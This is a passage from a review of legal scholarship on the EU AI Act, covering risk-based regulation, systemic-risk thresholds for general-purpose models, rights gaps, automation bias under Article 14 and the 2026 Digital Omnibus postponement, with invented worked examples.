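Ebers's most convincing criticism concerns the evidence. The Commission never explained how it chose the uses on its high-risk list, and it admitted that robust evidence of harm from AI was scarce. It relied heavily on a public consultation with closed questions. Parliament and the Council then added further uses with little justification. Because the list is fixed in advance, a minor tool, such as one that finds duplicate records, can fall within a high-risk field, and its provider must then document why it should be exempt. Companies may also face overlapping duties under data protection, medical device and machinery law. The Commission can amend the list, but he doubted that it could keep pace with the technology.

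Ebers thought the rules on general-purpose AI models departed furthest from the risk-based idea. A model with no particular use has no particular probability of harm, and the Act defines systemic risk by the scale of the impact on the EU market or society. The Act also presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations has the capabilities that trigger the stricter duties. Ebers objected that risk also depends on a model's design and use, that smaller models can be just as dangerous, and that France and Germany had lobbied for a threshold that would spare their own start-ups, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Even if he is right, the threshold could still be useful as a first filter. A company can count operations before anyone has used the model, when there is no record of harm, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

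Ebers believed the Commission could repair most of this without a new law. It could issue guidelines, amend the high-risk list based on evidence, and consider benefits separately and weigh them against risks. For general-purpose models, it could supplement or replace the count of operations with better measures, and work with industry and civil society on a common method for assessing systemic risk. He conceded that some conflicts with other EU laws would need legislation.

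The Omnibus has since dealt with two of his complaints. The Commission may now limit duties under the Act where certain product laws already give equal protection. The legislators also narrowed the term "safety component" to exclude product parts that only improve convenience or performance. They explained that the old definition risked making more systems high-risk than a risk-based approach could justify.

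Drawing on the legal scholars Karen Yeung and Lee Bygrave, Ebers himself raises a more basic objection, that harms to rights cannot be offset against benefits. An act either violates a right or it does not, and a calculation for society as a whole can hide a severe wrong to one person. Ebers agrees that risk-based law is hard to reconcile with fundamental rights, but he argues that other rules should supplement it and that it still helps regulators set priorities and use scarce resources well.

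That answer leaves a problem, because he also wants benefits to count for more in a law that exists partly to protect rights. A court's verdict is yes or no, but judges weigh interests to reach it, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights allows limits on most rights if they are necessary and proportionate. Even so, no benefit can justify destroying the essence of a right. A similar order would suit the AI Act, with unlawful harms excluded first and benefits weighed only against the remaining risks.

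### A CV-screening system in the loop

Suppose a provider develops software that screens job applications, which the Act treats as high-risk. The numbers here are invented. The provider tests the system on 10,000 past applicants, of whom recruiters had judged 1,000 to be qualified. It identifies a hazard, which is that the system marks down people with career gaps. It then estimates the risk and finds that the system wrongly rejects 200 qualified people, each of whom would lose a chance of a job. The provider judges this unacceptable, retrains the system to ignore career gaps and has a recruiter check borderline rejections. In a second test, the system wrongly rejects 50.

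The provider has cut the errors by three quarters, but it still has to decide whether the remaining 50 are acceptable. They affect 0.5 per cent of all applicants and 5 per cent of the qualified ones, and Article 9 does not specify which figure matters. If a further check would cost €100,000 and prevent ten errors, each avoided error would cost €10,000. Under a reasonableness test, the provider would have to decide what a lost chance of a job is worth, and under ALARP, whether €10,000 is grossly more than that. Under a literal reading of "technically feasible", it might have to pay for the check regardless. Ebers would also want to know how many errors recruiters make without the software. If they wrongly reject 100 qualified people, the system halves the number of errors.

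The total also doesn't show who the 50 are. If half the qualified applicants are women and 40 of the 50 are women, the system wrongly rejects 8 per cent of qualified women and 2 per cent of qualified men. That could be unlawful discrimination, and halving the total would not excuse it. The count of 50 depends on the recruiters' earlier judgments about who was qualified, which may also have been biased.

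A provider could document all of these steps and still leave many people worse off. The four articles interpret the duties, but none measures whether companies that fulfil them cause less harm. Nobody could have measured this yet, because the EU has postponed the date from which the high-risk duties apply. The Act's approach did not come from the articles either. The Commission's proposal was already risk-based in April 2021, before any of them appeared, and Parliament adopted its amendments on reasonableness in June 2023, two months before the journal published Fraser and Bello y Villarino's case for those amendments.

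## Theoretical, behavioural and policy criticism of the risk approach to AI

The lawyers who interpreted Article 9 assumed that a provider can estimate a risk and then decide whether it is acceptable. Other authors in the journal doubt that anyone can do this for the most capable models, or think the Act's risk categories miss important harms. They accept that AI needs regulation but disagree with the EU's approach.

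### Systemic risk as a name for uncertainty

Ebers objected that the rules on general-purpose AI models were hardly risk-based. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, went further, arguing that the Act's concept of systemic risk turns uncertainty about these models into a legal category without reducing it.

The term "systemic risk" comes from finance, where it means the danger that one failure will spread through the whole system, as happened in 2008. The AI Act defines it much more broadly, covering risks specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models if they significantly affect the EU market and can spread at scale. The effect may come from a model's reach or from harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". This could include damage to democratic debate. Economists can study past financial crises, but there is no record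 from which to calculate the probability of such damage.

The Act then defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Carey objects that this is circular, because a model qualifies by being as good as the best models, whatever they can do. Officials can only be sure that a model qualifies once somebody has built and tested it. He also considers the threshold of 10^25 training operations backward-looking, because legislators derived it from earlier models. About 25 models had passed it by 2025. The Commission may change the threshold and the other criteria as technology develops, so Carey concludes that legislators have postponed the decision about which risks to prevent. He compares the threshold to what the sociologist Niklas Luhmann called "empty formula-like obscurity", wording that gives the impression of action while leaving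 the problem unresolved.

Part of this criticism is overstated. Like Ebers, Carey objects that smaller models can also be dangerous, but the Commission can designate those as well. He also describes the threshold as a measure of operations per second, but it measures the total number of operations. Companies can therefore work out in advance whether they must notify the Commission, though not which harms to look for.

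One of Carey's examples supports a flexible category. The EU regulated the mesh size of fishing nets so that small fish could escape, because scientists believed this would protect stocks. Experts later questioned taking only the large fish, which can change the genetic make-up of a stock. Carey uses the case to show that law may depend on science that later changes, but it is also a good reason to let the Commission update a rule quickly. In *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) welcomed the rules on general-purpose AI models as a move from reactive to proactive governance, but questioned whether authorities could enforce them. A legislature that waited for reliable estimates would probably act only after the harm had occurred. Carey calls regulation essential and offers no better definition.

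Carey is more convincing about who decides what counts as a systemic risk. A voluntary code of practice explains how providers of the most capable models should assess and reduce systemic risks. More than a thousand stakeholders could take part in drafting it, including the companies whose models it covers. Carey expected the companies' technical expertise to steer the code towards risks that engineers can measure. As evidence, he cited the third draft, which moved risks to fundamental rights from the list that providers must assess to a list they may consider.

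The final code came out in July 2025, a month before his article. It lists four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The category is therefore less empty than he claimed. Signatories must also consider other risks, including those to fundamental rights, but they have more freedom to decide which of these matter, much as he predicted. A flexible category seems a sensible way to decide which models to watch, but it is a weaker way to decide what companies must prevent, unless a public authority is able and willing to overrule their choices.

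Carey's last objection concerns the line between models and systems. The duties on systemic risk fall on the model's provider, but people use the model inside a system, such as a chatbot or a drafting tool. Unless that system is high-risk, its provider has little more than transparency duties. A safer model should make every system built on it somewhat safer, but the model's provider cannot foresee every use. Carey concedes that stricter duties for firms that build on these models could overburden the small ones.

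### Rights and the uses that the categories miss

The Commission modelled the Act on EU product safety law, under which a manufacturer checks a product before selling it. In *The AI Act Roller Coaster*, Palmiotto (2025) traced how legislators raised or lowered the protection of fundamental rights during negotiations. In an earlier talk on the same research, *Fundamental rights protection in the AI Act*, she described a shift from treating AI as a product towards protecting rights, and said that EU institutions disagreed about both the problem and the remedy.

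In the final Act, legislators added a duty for public bodies and some companies to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. But they also exempted systems in high-risk fields that pose no significant risk, and they let providers judge this for themselves. Palmiotto used process tracing, which reconstructs a decision from the record of its steps. This method can help explain why a safeguard was added or removed, but it does not show whether the safeguard protects anyone.

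Rangone and Megale (2025), in *Risks Without Rights?*, found a gap concerning the use of AI to make laws and regulations. They sorted these uses by how directly the AI affects the decision.

| Group | Examples | Safeguards they propose |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Drafting a law, finding outdated rules, sorting responses to a consultation | Human oversight, transparency, explainability, public datasets |
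| Quasi-core | Grouping similar amendments, supporting an impact assessment | Transparency, public datasets |
| Ancillary | Transcripts, translations, summaries | Telling the public which tools each authority uses |

The Brazilian city of Porto Alegre has already approved an ordinance written with ChatGPT, and the Commission uses software to analyse consultation responses. Such software can distort a result without inventing anything. Suppose 900 people support a proposed pesticide ban, 600 farmers oppose it as too strict and 500 beekeepers oppose it as too weak. A program that groups all the opponents together will report that 1,100 of the 2,000 respondents oppose the ban, although 1,400 want a ban at least as strict as the one proposed.

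Rangone and Megale then looked for a rule that would apply. The high-risk list's heading for justice and democratic processes covers only courts, similar bodies and attempts to influence votes. A parliament that builds a model for its own use is not supplying it commercially, so the duties on general-purpose models may not apply either. Authorities must normally disclose that AI wrote a text informing the public, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. A parliament could usually claim this exception for a law. The Commission can add uses to the high-risk list only under the existing headings, so a new heading would need new legislation.

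The gap is wider than they suggest in one respect. They write that an authority using a system built on one of the most powerful models would share the obligations for systemic risk, but the Act places those obligations on the model's provider. The authority would normally have none of them, which is the problem Carey described.

They argue that a new act is unrealistic after so much political effort on the present one. They would prefer Commission guidelines and voluntary codes of conduct, under which parliaments and ministries would accept some of the high-risk duties, including assessing effects on fundamental rights. National rules are their second choice because safeguards would then differ from country to country.

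A voluntary code depends on the goodwill of the bodies it covers. But parliaments usually govern their own procedure, and many would have good constitutional reasons to resist outside supervision of their drafting. The case for stricter rules is also weak so far, since Rangone and Megale give no documented example of a law that AI distorted. Officials and elected members still read the drafts and vote on them. Rangone and Megale reply that they may trust the software too much to notice its mistakes.

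### Making overseers aware of automation bias

Article 14 names that tendency, automation bias. The provider of a high-risk system must enable the people who oversee it to "remain aware" that they may rely too much on its output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, and they found no explanation in the drafting history for why it names only this one. People also show the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, trusting an algorithm less than a person even when the algorithm is more accurate.

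Laux and Ruschemeier drew on existing psychological research rather than running experiments. That research, in fields such as aviation and medicine, treats automation bias mainly as a failure of attention. Tiredness, workload, task difficulty, training and screen design can all contribute. In an experiment they cite, the psychologist Linda Skitka and two colleagues found that people made fewer automation bias errors when they had to answer for their performance or accuracy.

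The evidence is more mixed than the article suggests. The article cites work by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc as showing the bias in public administration, but they found none. In their three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with civil servants, participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. The bias therefore seems to depend heavily on the setting.

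Even people who are aware of automation bias may not be able to correct it. An official with 200 files to clear by the evening may know that she should check the software's recommendations and still lack the time. A 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, which Laux and Ruschemeier cite on other points, concluded that training and instructions could not prevent the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier worry that providers will simply put a warning in the manual. They argue that this would not be enough because Article 14 requires effective oversight, so the measures should make the bias less likely. This is a sensible reading of the article's purpose, though it stretches the words "remain aware".

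Warnings about automation bias can also lead overseers to overrule too many correct decisions. In an invented example, a system makes 5 mistakes in 100 decisions. An overseer catches 2 of them and wrongly overrules 1 correct decision, which leaves 4 errors. After a strong warning, she catches 4 of the mistakes but overrules 8 correct decisions, which leaves 9 errors. Automation bias can therefore fall while decisions get worse. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that legislators may have accepted this outcome to keep people in charge. That is a defensible choice about autonomy, but it may not benefit a job applicant whom the overseer wrongly rejects.

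The law also divides responsibility for automation bias in a way that does not match its causes. Article 14 mentions the bias only among the duties of providers, who control the interface and the instructions. Deployers, the organisations that use the system, control the workload, the training and the working environment. Article 26 requires them to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Laux and Ruschemeier read the two articles together and conclude that deployers must also address the bias as far as they control its causes. A court could accept this reading, but the text doesn't plainly require it.

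A breach could bring a substantial fine if an authority could prove it. One bad decision is not enough to prove one, because a careful overseer can make the same mistake. Laux and Ruschemeier expect authorities to rely on experts who examine the working conditions and records, such as time stamps showing that somebody approved each recommendation within seconds.

Over-reliance on an AI system is even harder to prove when there is no agreed right answer. In one example, taken from other researchers, a recruitment system selects 3 of 10 women and 4 of 10 men for interview. Its provider has promised that no group's selection rate will fall below 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, so the system fails this test, although with groups this small, selecting one more woman would raise the ratio to 100 per cent. The deployer may still judge the selection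 fair, and EU discrimination law relies more on context than on a fixed percentage. An overseer who accepts the original list may therefore have trusted the system too much or made a reasonable judgment.

Laux and Ruschemeier would address this through the technical standards that European standards bodies are writing for the Act. These should refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, including research on other biases, and ideally bind deployers too. A company might then have to test its own oversight arrangements, or at least go through a checklist that psychologists had verified. Such a clause could change as the research improves. It would also refer to research findings, whereas Fraser and Bello y Villarino feared that "state of the art" would come to mean whatever the industry already does. But the research is unsettled, as Laux and Ruschemeier admit, so a company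 could probably find a study to support a cheap measure.

Standards for high-risk systems would not help people affected by systems that are exempt from the high-risk category. A provider can claim the exemption if, for instance, its system is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper review. Automation bias can make that claim false in practice, because the reviewer may follow the system anyway. Laux and Ruschemeier would therefore require providers to address the bias before claiming the exemption. This would add little burden and would at least put the provider's reasoning on record.

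### Omnibus laws and the postponed duties

The standards were late, and this became one of the Commission's main arguments for changing the Act. In November 2025 it proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, arguing that companies could not sensibly comply with the high-risk duties while standards were missing and member states were slow to designate the authorities and certification bodies. It also wanted lighter paperwork for smaller firms, which have fewer staff to handle it. The proposal reflected a wider concern, prominent since Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, that heavy regulation was holding European companies back.

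The European Union adopted the Omnibus as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 on 8 July 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July, as the law firm White & Case reported in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The Omnibus delayed the high-risk duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for stand-alone systems, such as those used in recruitment and credit scoring, and by 12 months, to 2 August 2028, for systems built into regulated products, such as lifts and toys. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes, the list of banned practices also grew from eight to ten, and the new bans apply from 2 December 2026.

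This mixture fits De Gregorio and Ruschemeier's argument in *From a Right-Based Approach to Competitiveness?* (2026), written before legislators adopted the AI part of the Commission's proposals. They criticised the proposals as deregulatory but denied that the EU was retreating from digital regulation as a whole. It was still preparing new laws, such as a Digital Networks Act, and enforcing the Digital Services Act, under which the Commission had fined the social network X €120 million. They expected the combination of simplification and expansion to make the law more complicated. Enforcing an existing law is not quite expanding regulation, but it does show that the Commission still wanted to supervise technology companies.

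They also saw a drawback in the delay itself. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. A recruitment tool sold to private employers in November 2027 could therefore escape the duties for as long as its design stays much the same. The postponement would benefit companies that had waited, but not those that had already paid to comply.

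De Gregorio and Ruschemeier would put enforcement first. National authorities differ in funding, staff and priorities, and their mandates overlap. In data protection, much of the work falls on the Irish authority because many large technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland. They suggest more support for national authorities, joint guidelines, clearer rules about who handles a case, and perhaps an EU body for some cross-border cases. They are wary of giving too much enforcement power to the Commission, which is also a political institution. But authorities need a reasonably clear duty to enforce it well, and the missing standards were supposed to provide some of that clarity. Better-funded authorities could have issued guidance in the meantime, but they could not have replaced the standards quickly.

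In *The Omnibus Road to Constitutional Drift* (2025), an article for the legal site Verfassungsblog, Alemanno objected that none of the six omnibus packages proposed earlier that year had received a proper impact assessment or a full public consultation. The Commission justified this for the first package, on corporate sustainability, by citing urgency and the assessments it had made for the original laws. Alemanno replied that it could give the same reasons for almost any omnibus, which would turn an exception to its own rules into a standing exemption.

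In 2015 he worried about the Commission pressing its assessment methods on Parliament. His position has changed less since then than it might seem, because in both cases he wanted to limit the Commission's control over lawmaking. The Court of Justice leaves the Commission some room, however, because it lets legislators do without an impact assessment in a "particular situation" if they have enough information to judge whether a measure is proportionate. The Commission's original 2021 assessment of the AI Act could supply some of that information, but it predates the proposed postponement and could not cover the effects of the delay.

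Later in November 2025 the journal issued a call for papers, *Omnibus Legislation and EU Regulatory Reform* (2025), for a special issue planned for December 2026 with Alemanno as guest editor. The call invited critical, supportive and ambivalent contributions, though it already described omnibus acts as "vehicles for substantive deregulatory policy change". The topics included whether courts can review such laws and what evidence legislators need before they bundle changes.

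The postponement also delays the evidence that could settle some of these disputes. Carey argues mainly from the Act's text and from examples, as do Rangone and Megale, while Laux and Ruschemeier rely on other people's experiments, many of them older than today's language models. It will be some time before anyone knows whether providers respond to the awareness rule by merely adding a line to the manual. Psychologists could run experiments sooner, warning one group of overseers about automation bias, giving another group fewer cases, and counting the mistakes each group lets through and the correct decisions it overrules.
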